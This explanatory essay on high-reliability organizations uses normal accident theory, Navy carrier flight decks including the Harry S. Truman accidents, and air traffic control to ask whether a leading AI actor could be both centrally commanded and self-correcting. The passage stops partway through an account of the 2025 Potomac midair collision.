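# High-reliability organizations and whether a leading AI actor could be both centrally commanded and self-correcting

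## The problem of central command and local knowledge

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious failures than one would expect given its hazards. The term comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who in the mid-1980s began to study US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a Californian power company. Each had a firm chain of command, yet people low in the ranks made urgent decisions that a more conventional hierarchy would have passed up to a superior. Researchers have since written extensively about how this is possible, and hospitals in particular have tried to copy it.

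The same puzzle arises in AI policy, where some people think the transition to advanced AI would be safer with a single leading actor, meaning one company, government project or coalition well ahead of all others in capability. Rivals in a close race have reason to skimp on testing, and none of them can slow down alone without losing its place. A leader with a comfortable margin could stop, wait or change course, and all its members would follow because one body gives the orders. Others worry that the whole organization could also follow that body into a mistake, and that there may be nobody in a position to point out the mistake, or nobody the leader has to listen to.

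Coherence is an organization's ability to settle on one course and have all its parts follow it. Self-correction is its ability to notice its own errors and act on them before they cause serious harm. The frontline usually notices the errors. It consists of the people or AI systems, whatever their rank, that do the hazardous work and see its state first.

Central command and self-correction can each weaken the other. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, acted coherently. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) traces how its management committed it to high-risk home loans. In the spring of 2005 the chief risk officer, James Vanasek, warned the executive committee that this was exactly the wrong moment to take on more risk. Nothing changed, and he resigned. His successor, Ron Cathcart, told the chief executive that a federal regulator was about to downgrade the bank's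 health rating. The chief executive said he did not like to hear bad news and left before Cathcart had finished his sentence. From late 2007 the bank kept Cathcart out of board meetings, and in September 2008 the government seized the bank.

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick 2007), an earlier edition of the same book, describes the opposite problem. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, to burn off dry fuel. By three in the morning the man in charge, Mike Powell, had too few people left to contain it, and he asked the regional dispatch centre for twenty more. The dispatcher would not approve the request before a supervisor came in at seven. Dispatch then refused to release a crew until someone declared that the fire had escaped, and the people on the mountain replied that they needed the crew to prevent that. The two sides also argued about who would pay. The crew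 arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped at one and did $1 billion of damage. People at the fire had seen the danger, but nobody could make several agencies, each with its own rules and budget, act on it together. The dispatch rule presumably existed to keep crews free for real emergencies. A more unified command would have overridden the rule, but would also have lost whatever protection it gave on other nights.

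### Perrow's dilemma

The sharpest version of this trade-off is the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which grew out of his explanation of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering response to danger, can fail because it makes a system more complicated.

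Parts of any system sometimes fail, so designers add alarms, buffers and redundancy, meaning more than one person, unit or device able to do a task or catch an error in it. Now and then, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. How likely that is depends on interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has much more of it than an assembly line. Whether the trouble then spreads depends on tight coupling, in which one step follows another so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will sometimes fail badly however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system,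 not because they are frequent.

The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow notes that three of them had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

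In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the whole, so they must be able to give one order and have everybody obey it at once. In a complex system, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd interaction between small failures, so they need discretion. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, adds in its account of the theory that operators also need to deal directly with one another, because nobody can write a routine in advance for such a problem. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled thus seems to need two structures that exclude each other, and Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to have both.

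Crossing the two properties gives four cases. The examples in the table are Perrow's, and the advice follows SINTEF's version of his argument.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: centralize | Nuclear power plant: centralize and decentralize at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office: either will work | University: decentralize |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what happened, even if they can't stop the water. A university has many interactions that nobody planned, but it has slack because another dean can stand in for an absent one, and the faculty can delay or reverse a bad decision. In a post office, it hardly matters how the managers share authority. Of the four, only a nuclear plant has both unplanned interactions and little slack, so it needs central command and local discretion at the same time and can't have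 both.

Perrow found that designers and managers mostly settled the conflict in favour of central control, which they already preferred. Where a single accident could kill hundreds, he wanted society to abandon the technology, scale it back sharply or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled. The dilemma matters to the case for an AI leader because unity of command addresses only the problem of tight coupling. If advanced AI systems also interact in ways that their developers cannot foresee, unity of command may take discretion away from the people best placed to notice those interactions.

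Normal accident theory applies to fewer disasters than its fame might suggest. Perrow himself did not classify the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the Exxon Valdez oil tanker accident in Alaska, the gas leak at Bhopal or the explosion at Chernobyl as normal accidents. People made large, avoidable mistakes in each, so better organization might have helped.

A system can also move from one cell of the table to another. In November 2004 the crew of Snorre A, an oil platform in the North Sea with 261 people aboard, lost control of a well during an operation that the planners had not thought especially dangerous. Gas rose through the sea. The crew needed drilling mud to regain control, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas, and the main power used to pump mud into the well was off because of the same risk. SINTEF concludes that a system that seems moderately complex can become dramatically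 more complex when something unexpected happens. If so, no single structure suits it all the time, and an organization might do better to change who decides as conditions change.

### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former US Marine attack pilot, had served with Perrow on a commission after Three Mile Island. At Berkeley he worked with Gene Rochlin, who had come from physics, and Karlene Roberts, who studied organizational behaviour. Their own field's reasoning implied that organizations working under such demanding conditions were bound to fail eventually, yet some were doing far better than that. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes this paradox as the origin of the project. Most of the literature at the time dealt with accidents, which are easier to explain afterwards, but the Berkeley group decided to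 study normal operations.

The researchers chose three field sites: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the peacetime flight operations of two nuclear-powered carriers (the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson), and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company. According to Bourrier, they began at the power company with the departments that generated and distributed electricity, and added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant later. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts counts Diablo Canyon itself as the third site. She recalls that the work began with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations felt they faced the same challenges. Over the next three years, a team of senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time, watching the work and learning some of the jobs.

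The group deliberately chose organizations that already met or beat the standard of reliability that society set for them, and it never drew a sample to find out which others might qualify. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still picks its cases by their success, which limits what those cases can prove. The organizations also had to deliver a service. Keeping every aircraft on the ground would be safe, for example, but an air traffic system that did so would provide no service. And they could not rely on trial and error to learn their main task, because the first error might leave no chance to try again.

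Rochlin was uneasy about the label "high reliability", which seemed to him to imply an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. According to Bourrier, the group was most impressed by how ready people in these organizations were to keep doubting whether their existing policies and practices would ever be sufficient, and Rochlin's term comes closer to describing this.

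### Weick's answer

The psychologist Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined the group. His 1987 paper in the *California Management Review*, "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability", replied to Perrow. Weick agreed that dangerous systems need both central control and local discretion, but argued that a system can have both.

Weick thought an organization could centralize by training its members in advance, not only by giving orders. If the training is thorough enough that they share the same assumptions about what matters, what counts as danger and what to do first, they can handle problems alone and their separate decisions will still fit together. Suppose two operators at opposite ends of a plant cannot reach each other or a supervisor. If both have learned to shut down whenever a reading makes no sense, both will shut down, as if someone had ordered it.

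Written rules can do some of this, but only for situations that the rule-makers imagined. Denison (1989) cites Weick's article for the idea that internalized values coordinate people better than explicit regulations do. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, stresses Weick's advice to raise human complexity to match that of the technology, through better communication and suitable delegation, so he was not asking for people who all saw the same things. Later accounts keep both shared values and delegation. The conditions that *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists from theorists in this tradition include leaders who press the priority of safety on the whole organization and authority for those closest to a danger to respond to it.

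Shared assumptions also have a drawback. Roberts quotes Barry Turner, an earlier writer on disasters, who said in 1978, in what he called a caricature, that organizations achieve coordination by persuading decision makers to "agree they will all neglect the same kinds of considerations". At Washington Mutual, for example, the culture drifted towards the idea that everybody was in sales, and Weick and Sutcliffe point out that people who think this way will interpret a weak sign of failure as a sales matter. Training people to share assumptions can become a common-cause failure, a single cause that defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. An AI leader whose staff and AI systems had all absorbed the same assumptions would run that risk too. Weick's answer to Perrow works only if people also share a habit of questioning their assumptions.

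### The five principles and deference to expertise

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the Berkeley findings, and much that followed them, to five principles.

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat any lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system, and they study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm and did not.
- Reluctance to simplify: when a problem looks familiar, they take that as a reason to check what is different this time.
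- Sensitivity to operations: they keep their attention on the work as the frontline is actually doing it, regardless of plans and intentions.
- Commitment to resilience: they expect some errors to get through, and they train to contain them and keep going.
- Deference to expertise: they let the person who knows most about the problem at hand decide, whatever that person's rank.

*Organizing for Reliable Work*, a digest from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes the high-reliability principles as lessons from a "struggle for alertness" and warns that constant unease is hard to sustain.

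Deference to expertise is the principle most relevant to Perrow's argument. Authority moves from the formal hierarchy to whoever best understands the problem, but only when the tempo rises or an emergency begins. This differs from voting because one technician who understands the fault outweighs a roomful of officers who do not. The technician's autonomy is limited to deciding that problem, within goals and training that the organization has set. Managers keep monitoring such decisions and, as Roberts reports, step in when they see something about to go wrong. The formal hierarchy stays in place throughout and governs routine work.

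Expertise also differs from seniority, since a person can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. At Cerro Grande, the dispatcher who waited for a supervisor at three in the morning was deferring to authority, although the people with the relevant knowledge were on the mountain. Weick also sees a possible error in the other direction, which is relying too much on an expert. Later that morning Paul Gleason, a legend among American wildland firefighters, took charge of the fire. Weick raises the possibility, which he calls remote, that others then relaxed their own watch because they assumed someone of Gleason's stature would catch any problem. Gleason was well aware of his own limits, but the people around him may not have recognized them.

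## Aircraft carrier flight decks

Of the Berkeley group's three field sites, the carriers had the steepest hierarchy and the least stable working conditions. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described for a naval readership how the crews coped. The team followed the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt. The researchers talked with sailors of all ranks, observed drills and tried some of the work themselves. One of them practised parking aircraft on the model that deck handlers use, and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side to clear it.

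The authors called their findings preliminary. They had seen only a few aspects of carrier operations, did not claim a comprehensive view, and had barely begun to compare carriers with other organizations. They were also the Navy's guests, writing in the Navy's own journal, and they concluded that safe flying requires a certain minimum budget, which the Navy presumably welcomed. The article is good evidence that people in a steep hierarchy can work in the way it describes, but it contains few figures and is weaker evidence of how much safer this makes them.

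The youth and turnover of a carrier crew would seem to make reliability difficult. Many members are about twenty years old, half the officers leave each year, and almost everyone aboard changes within about forty months. After a refit, the crew spends weeks learning to handle single aircraft on the deck, then many more weeks working up to a crowded deck. Much of what they learn isn't in any manual. The Navy's written procedures, which the authors call "the book of historical errors", forbid actions that have gone badly before but offer little guidance on doing the work well. Chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists who move between similar ships, bring much of the unwritten knowledge with them. All but the most junior sailors teach others while learning their own jobs.

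"The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization" expresses doubt that any single person in the Navy knew all the tasks on a carrier and how they fit together. The Carl Vinson's attempt to introduce a computer system called ZOG illustrated the problem, because the system could work as intended only if somebody entered nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations. A captain can therefore command a carrier but cannot direct the work on its deck in detail. That work also moves too fast for the crew to refer every problem upwards, so the deck has both of the properties in Perrow's dilemma.

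### One landing

When a fighter returns to the ship, controllers guide it in by radar, and lights on the deck help the pilot judge the final descent. The pilot lowers a hook to catch one of the steel cables stretched across the deck. Each cable runs below to an arresting engine, which absorbs the aircraft's momentum. According to the Associated Press, the cable has to stop a 50,000-pound jet within a few hundred feet.

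The crew resets the arresting-gear engines for each aircraft, so somebody first has to identify the aircraft and establish its speed and weight. The four engines are in separate compartments, and a different team sets each one by hand. If the setting is too heavy for the aircraft, the cable can pull the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft may roll off the deck into the sea. People repeat the settings in Primary Flight Control, which is the tower overlooking the deck, and on the deck-level platform where the landing signal officer watches the approach.

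As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening to the talk on its communication channels. To the researchers, this talk at first sounded like chatter, with little order or substance. They later realized that experienced sailors hardly followed the words but listened for anything that did not fit the routine, and reacted to it almost at once.

The tower decides whether the deck is open for landing. The landing signal officer, who can see the aircraft, can wave it off, and the pilot then flies round for another attempt. An operator below deck whose machinery is not ready must call "foul deck", which also prevents the landing. A junior sailor below deck, who cannot see the aircraft, can therefore stop a landing that the pilot, the tower and the landing signal officer all expected to go ahead.

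### The duty to stop

Stop authority is a frontline member's right, and often duty, to halt work without first asking a superior. Rochlin and colleagues report that any sailor working on the flight deck, however junior, has the right and the duty to halt flying at once when he sees good reason to. Superiors may review his judgement afterwards and even criticize it, but they do not penalize him for a false alarm, and they often congratulate him publicly for a true one. Rochlin and colleagues explain that sailors need this authority because trouble on the deck can develop faster than a question can go up the chain of command and an answer come back.

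Protecting sailors who raise false alarms matters as much as giving them the right to call a halt. Suppose a needless halt costs $60,000 in fuel and delay, and the aircraft at risk is worth $60 million. Even ignoring the lives of the crew, a halt is worth calling whenever the chance of losing the aircraft is above one in a thousand. Many of a sensible sailor's halts will therefore prove unnecessary. If he expected to be punished for them, he would wait until he was nearly sure, which would often be too late. Calling a halt is also a duty, so he may have to explain why he kept quiet.

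Stop authority is narrow, however. The sailor can halt the landings, but his superiors decide what happens next and when to resume. A halt is also not always safe, because the aircraft overhead have to land before they run out of fuel. The arrangement suits a danger that one person can see and others can check within minutes.

### Argument and rank

The crew often relied on formal orders and salutes, as the researchers had expected, but not when planning or conducting flights. Each day, officers from many units settle the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the phone. They have to weigh the missions against training, maintenance, weapons loading and moving aircraft around a crowded deck. Each officer presses the others for support and resists demands that would compromise the safety or later performance of his own unit. They take the matter to a superior only when they reach an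 impasse, which is rare.

Rochlin and colleagues nevertheless call rank "the lubricant that makes the informal processes work". Everybody's place in the hierarchy is clear and mostly stable, and promotion follows regular rules. An officer who gives way over tomorrow's schedule does not lose his position by doing so. Officers of the same rank do compete for ratings, but each benefits if the whole unit performs well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. A superior's power to end any argument probably also helps, because it gives officers a reason to settle arguments themselves.

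The result is one plan that every unit follows after having had the chance to object to it. This is some evidence that coherence and self-correction can support each other, although it comes from observation and interviews with people who had done well under the system. The officers interviewed thought that abuses of the rating system were uncommon and that politics was a minor factor below the rank of captain, which leaves open how freely people argue above that rank.

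### How deck crews fit their actions together

An organization could have all these rules and still employ people who think only about their own task. In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) tried to define what the deck crews did beyond following rules. They called it a collective mind, meaning a pattern of "heedful interrelations of actions". Each person contributes an action, pictures how it fits with what the others are doing, and subordinates it to the joint task.

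An arresting-gear operator contributes to a landing by setting his engine. He represents the system when he also pictures the pilot who is about to rely on that setting. He subordinates his action to the landing when he holds back his "ready" report because something seems slightly wrong, even though the delay makes his own team look slow. An equally skilled operator without that picture might report ready as soon as he had finished his own checklist. On this view, a crew can lose reliability without losing any skilled people, because reliability depends on how its members connect their work.

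Weick, in an essay about a fatal forest fire, adds that people who keep a mental picture of the group can take over a role when someone else drops out. He also recalls that the people on carriers who avoided accidents refused to get into anything without making sure they had a way out. The theory is hard to test. Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations* points out that Weick and Roberts used flight operations to illustrate their concepts. It would be easy to call a crew heedful after the fact because nothing went wrong.

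### A million settings

A ship has no room for spare departments, so the Navy gets much of its redundancy from people who know each other's jobs. In the Combat Direction Center, Rochlin and colleagues report, relatively junior officers make crucial decisions about fighting the ship while several other people are usually "just watching" them. Each of the center's tasks also has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or in its escorts. During one drill, the researchers saw other members of the bridge crew take over from simulated casualties. The Navy also tries to keep units working below capacity, so that if one fails, others can take on some of its work.

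The article's best numbers are on errors in setting the arresting gear. In April 1987 the Enterprise recorded her 250,000th arrested landing. Crews had to set four engines for each landing, or about a million settings in all, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From these figures, the article estimates the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million.

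The estimate is plausible but rough. At one serious error per million settings, six or seven errors imply six or seven million settings across the fleet, which is believable if one ship alone had made a million. The Enterprise's clean record adds little evidence by itself, because at that rate a ship would still complete a million settings without a serious error about 37% of the time.

The records also omit setting errors that somebody corrected in time, because the Navy did not require crews to report them. One serious error per million settings could mean that crews got one setting in a thousand wrong and their colleagues missed one in a thousand of those errors. It could equally mean that crews got one in ten thousand wrong and their colleagues missed one in a hundred. The second crew would be better at setting engines but far worse at catching mistakes. An organization preoccupied with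 failure would want to know which kind of crew it had, and records of these near misses could have shown the difference.

A dozen listeners would be ample protection if their lapses were independent, meaning that one listener's lapse had no bearing on another's. If each missed 30% of errors, the chance of all twelve missing a given error would be 0.3^12, or about 5 in 10 million.

Now suppose a common cause hides 1% of errors from everyone. For example, the tower might misidentify an aircraft, so that four teams set the wrong weight as instructed and all the listeners hear what they expect. The twelve listeners then miss all of that 1%, plus a negligible share of the rest, so their combined miss rate is about 1%, nearly 19,000 times higher than before. The table gives the share of errors that get past different numbers of listeners.

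| Listeners | All errors independent | 1% of errors hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1.07% |
| 12 | 0.00005% | 1.00% |

If there is a common cause, adding listeners beyond about six makes almost no difference. Halving the share of hidden errors would help more than adding a hundred people to the channel. The 30% and 1% figures are assumptions, since nobody measured either on a carrier, but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values.

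The Navy had partly protected the arresting gear against this. Separate teams in separate compartments set the four engines, so Rochlin and colleagues thought that all four could go wrong together only through a failure in the tower, which had further independent checks. The landing signal officer seems an especially valuable check, because this officer watches the aircraft itself rather than relying on a report of it. But separating the teams does not protect them against causes that affect the whole crew, such as exhaustion or poor training.

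### Limits seen on board

One carrier that the team followed had its training period cut by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew succeeded, and the referees adjusted their evaluation to compensate, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. Officers and sailors were openly unhappy with how they had performed. Anyone ashore who learned only that the ship had passed would not have known about the added risk or the crew's dissatisfaction.

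The researchers blamed part of the danger on the Navy's "can-do" culture. They found the Navy "visibly reluctant" to admit that a unit was not ready until the danger was already severe. Admitting this takes a different kind of courage from stopping operations on deck, which even the lowest-ranked sailor can do. A sailor who sees a hazard in front of an incoming aircraft has a clear moment to speak, but an undertrained crew becomes a hazard gradually, and the officer who reports it may seem to be confessing his own failure.

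Discipline may also discourage sailors from reporting mistakes. One carrier captain who wanted his crews to report their mistakes also jailed a catapult operator for absence. These policies need not conflict, because absence is a breach of duty that can endanger those left to work without the operator, while a wrong setting is usually an honest mistake that others can correct only if they hear about it. But a sailor who has just made a serious mistake has to trust the captain to make the same distinction.

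The deck's habits also did not extend to the whole ship. Roberts noted that the navigation bridge worked under more formal, traditional rules, and thought that something like the deck's stop authority would help there too. The Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, around the time of the research. The researchers suspected that the cause was at least partly a difficult exercise that combined elements of two usually separate ones.

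### The Harry S. Truman

Investigations of a recent deployment allow a harder test because they cover accidents rather than normal operations. The carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts spent much of December 2024 to May 2025 fighting Houthi forces in Yemen, under repeated drone and missile attack. In four accidents, they lost three fighter jets and the carrier hit a merchant ship. *Investigations Show Failures Behind Carrier Harry S. Truman Collision* (LaGrone, Shelbourne and Burchett, 2025), published by the naval news service USNI News, reports that the investigating officers independently judged all four preventable.

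The collision happened on 12 February 2025 near Port Said, Egypt. The ship was behind schedule and travelling at 19 knots through crowded water, and according to AP it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop. Investigators mainly blamed the officer in charge of the bridge watch, but also found that the captain and the navigator had "abdicated" their responsibility. The navigator called the captain to the bridge two minutes before the impact. The captain's turn probably reduced the damage, and nobody was hurt, although eight sailors were within ten feet of the point of impact.

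Rochlin and colleagues had admired the carrier as a school where everyone learns on the job. The investigators of this collision found that learning on the job was a weakness on the bridge. Among carrier bridge watchstanders, only those from the Navy's surface warfare branch had to attend a navigation and seamanship course, so the others learned entirely on the job. Constant practice can pass on poor seamanship as readily as good, and an outside standard might have revealed the difference.

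On 28 April, the bridge crew turned the ship sharply to avoid a ballistic missile while sailors in the hangar were moving a fighter. They had removed its chocks and chains, and it rolled into the sea with its towing tractor. Investigators thought the fighter's brakes had probably failed. But neither the flight deck's control room nor the hangar's had heard or acknowledged the bridge's warning, so the people who needed to know about the turn did not expect it. In Weick and Roberts's terms, the bridge and the hangar each acted without an adequate picture of the other. The Navy's accounts differ on whether anyone broke the rules. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) describes all actions as within standard procedure, but the admiral who signed off the investigation attributed the main problems to a failure to follow procedures.

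The first fighter had been lost four months earlier, on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg, which coordinated the group's air defence, mistook two returning Navy jets for enemy missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed within 100 feet of the second jet. Several protections had failed at the same time. The cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft was malfunctioning, and the watchstanders who had just come on duty did not know this. Preparations for a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and a radar aircraft that had been watching the area had broken down.

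Equipment was only part of the explanation. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, but failed to apply "formal forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The investigators also concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The crews had little practice together because a shortage of refuelling ships had cut their joint training from a planned ten days to two. The group's chief of staff said they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try another way.

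The habit of stopping may also be harder to transfer from a flight deck to air defence. A needless halt on the deck usually wastes a little fuel and time. If a sailor wrongly stops his captain from shooting at a missile, many people may die. Letting the captain fire is also dangerous, and the sailor has only seconds to decide. Praising every honest halt would not solve this problem. The sailor needs another way to check what the contact is, and the captain had fired without using one.

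The last accident happened on the evening of 6 May, the 52nd consecutive day of flying, when an arresting cable snapped as it was stopping a fighter. The aircraft was by then too slow to take off again and went over the side. Both crew members ejected safely. The fault was in a sheave damper, a hydraulic shock absorber for the cable. Somebody had failed to fit the right washer, and a large connecting pin gradually worked loose until it broke.

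The Truman's crew had several opportunities to notice the problem. They had carried out maintenance on 5 May, made a check before operations the next day and were supposed to inspect the equipment between rounds of landings. Then the damper's ready light began to flicker between green (ready) and yellow (not ready). Procedure required the operator to call "foul deck", but he tried to solve the problem himself. He had a duty to stop and, unlike the sailors in the hangar, a warning, but he apparently was not ready to treat an ambiguous signal as enough reason to stop.

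The checks were not independent, because the same tired, understaffed and poorly trained group maintained the arresting gear and inspected the work. Each further inspection therefore added much less protection than it appeared to on paper. Only one of the three quality-assurance posts for the gear was filled, and the team that ran it had shrunk from 50 people to 34, ten of them on temporary duty. Investigators found that knowledge was low throughout the team, and they thought fatigue had led the crew to cut corners on both maintenance and oversight.

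How many inspections failed depends on when the fault began. Task & Purpose reports that the crew reassembled the gear wrongly on the morning of the accident. USNI News reports that nobody found the washer and that the fault may have existed for days or weeks. AP adds that the pin moved over at least 50 landings, but these could have taken place in one day or several, since a carrier in the 1980s might handle 150 to 250 landings on a busy day.

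Nobody had set the engine for the wrong weight in this accident, so it does not refute the 1987 estimate of one serious error per million, but it does show how little of the danger that estimate covered. The gear can fail in other ways, and a crew with an excellent record of choosing the right setting may still maintain the machinery badly.

Combat and exhaustion clearly contributed to all this, and Navy officials praised the group's performance over its nine months at sea. But Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, who had commanded the group, refused to blame the arresting-gear failure on one operator or the pace of the war. He wrote that people "at all levels of leadership were complicit" in letting the maintenance programme collapse. Sailors had earlier told the collision's investigators about a culture of "just get it done", which is close to the can-do reluctance the Berkeley team saw four decades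 before.

The Navy removed the captain a week after the collision but declined to publish what it did to most of the others. A senior official said only that the measures ranged from making people requalify for their posts to proceedings under military law. In the hangar case, AP reports, investigators recommended withdrawing the qualifications of the sailor who operated the fighter's brakes, because he had shown gaps in his knowledge. Witnesses said he was trying to brake while the wheels rolled freely. Nobody could establish why the brakes had not worked, because the aircraft was on the seabed.

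## Air traffic control

Unlike a carrier's crew, who work for one captain on one ship, American air traffic controllers are spread over hundreds of buildings, and a dozen people who never meet may handle a single flight. Controllers in a tower handle aircraft on and near the runways, those at an approach facility guide them through the busy airspace around a city, and those at a larger centre guide them between cities. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and the controller in charge of a sector has to keep the aircraft in it a set distance apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, approves the routes and employs most of the controllers.

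The Berkeley group counted air traffic control as highly reliable because the aircraft it handled so rarely collided. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) used air traffic control, the carriers and the power company to describe authority shifts, in which high workload or danger changes who makes decisions until it passes.

### Three modes of authority

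La Porte and Consolini found three patterns of authority in the same organization, often among the same people on the same day.

| Mode | Trigger | Who decides | Feedback from below | Return to routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary workload | Superiors, by rank and written procedure | Superiors expect compliance and seek little feedback | This is the default |
| High-tempo | Workload near the limit | Whoever has the skill for the task, with help from colleagues | People seek it and offer it constantly | Rank and procedure take over again as the load falls |
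| Emergency | A recognized danger | People in roles they have rehearsed | Little time for it | The special roles lapse when the danger is over |

In routine mode, the organization looks like any other bureaucracy, so someone who inspected a control centre on a quiet afternoon might conclude that there was nothing unusual to learn from it. The high-tempo mode impressed the researchers. In this mode, which begins without any announcement, people defer to expertise.

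In this scheme, people have the most freedom between routine work and emergencies, when the work is hard but still familiar. In an emergency, when the danger is greatest, they return to a script. It differs from routine procedure because they have practised it for a particular kind of trouble and everyone already knows their part. They have to do most of their arguing about the script beforehand, in drills.

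### A busy sector

In La Porte and Consolini's account, colleagues gather round unasked when traffic in a sector builds until the aircraft fill the columns of eleven on the controller's screen. They serve as extra pairs of eyes and help mainly by asking questions. A colleague who sees two aircraft converging might ask whether the controller has noticed the second one, but would not tell him to turn it. The supervisor is often there too but rarely gives directions.

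Questions suit this work because the controller knows where every aircraft should be in the next few minutes, while the onlookers have only part of that picture. He may already have dealt with the conflict, in which case a question takes him a second to answer, but an order might make him undo a plan that was about to work. Asking questions also leaves the controller as the only person talking to the pilots, so they never receive contradictory instructions. When traffic thins out, the colleagues return to their own work and the supervisor resumes the usual supervisory role.

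Like the listeners on a carrier's communication channel, the extra people watching the screen are vulnerable to common-cause failure, because they will all miss an aircraft that the screen doesn't show.

A change of wind at San Francisco is harder because it affects many controllers at once. Aircraft take off and land into the wind, so when it turns, controllers have to reverse the flow of traffic, sometimes when the airspace is nearly full. Neighbouring sectors have to reverse together, so someone has to choose the moment for everyone. Each controller then has to decide what to do with the aircraft caught halfway. This is a small-scale version of Perrow's dilemma, and controllers can handle it as part of the job because they all know the alternative traffic pattern in advance. That is roughly the kind of shared preparation Weick had in mind.

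### Grounding every aircraft, 11 September 2001

The largest shift of authority in the system's history happened, unrehearsed, when hijackers attacked New York and Washington. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, set out the sequence in its 2004 report. The second aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 9:03. Two minutes later the control centre for the New York region closed its airspace, barring aircraft from entering, leaving or crossing it. Michael McCormick was in charge there, according to McGee, who collected recollections of the day for the History channel. At about 9:42 the FAA's national command centre in Virginia learned that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its operations manager, Ben Sliney, on his first day in the post, ordered every facility to have all aircraft land at the nearest airport.

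*Dead Reckoning*, a study of air traffic control by the Columbia University sociologist Diane Vaughan, reports that more than 650 facilities then landed four thousand flights in two hours. The Commission counted about 4,500 aircraft, including private ones, and all of them landed safely.

Sliney's order was short because nobody in Virginia could work out where each of thousands of aircraft should land. The nearest airport might have a runway too short for a large jet, or a full ramp. Controllers had to choose an airport for each aircraft, agree on it with the pilot and pass the aircraft to a neighbouring controller who was doing the same. They had no procedure for clearing the sky, but they regularly diverted aircraft around storms and closed runways, so they improvised with skills they had practised separately. The grounding fits none of La Porte and Consolini's modes exactly, because the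 command came from the top, as in an emergency, while the work proceeded as it does in a busy sector.

The task also suited this division of labour unusually well. Everyone understood the goal, no controller had a reason to resist it, and each could see for himself whether his aircraft had landed.

On the same morning, within minutes of the second impact, the Boston control centre told its controllers to warn the pilots in its airspace to secure their cockpits. It also asked the national command centre to send a similar warning to the whole country. The Commission found no evidence that the command centre acted on the request. Hijackers took over United flight 93 at 9:28. An earlier warning might not have saved the flight, since a warning from an airline dispatcher had reached the cockpit four minutes before the attack. But Boston had seen the danger and done all it could, and it could not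 itself warn pilots outside its airspace.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report a year later. The report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), follows the flights almost second by second.

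The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank opposite Reagan National Airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was approaching from the south to land on the main runway. The tower controller asked its crew to land instead on runway 33, whose approach crosses Route 4, because he needed gaps between arrivals for departures. The captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to," but agreed.

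The controller was handling both the airport's own traffic and the helicopters, which are separate jobs at busy times. He told the helicopter's crew about the jet when the two aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart and the jet was one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot answered that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, under which a pilot is responsible for watching the other aircraft and keeping clear of it. The controller agreed.

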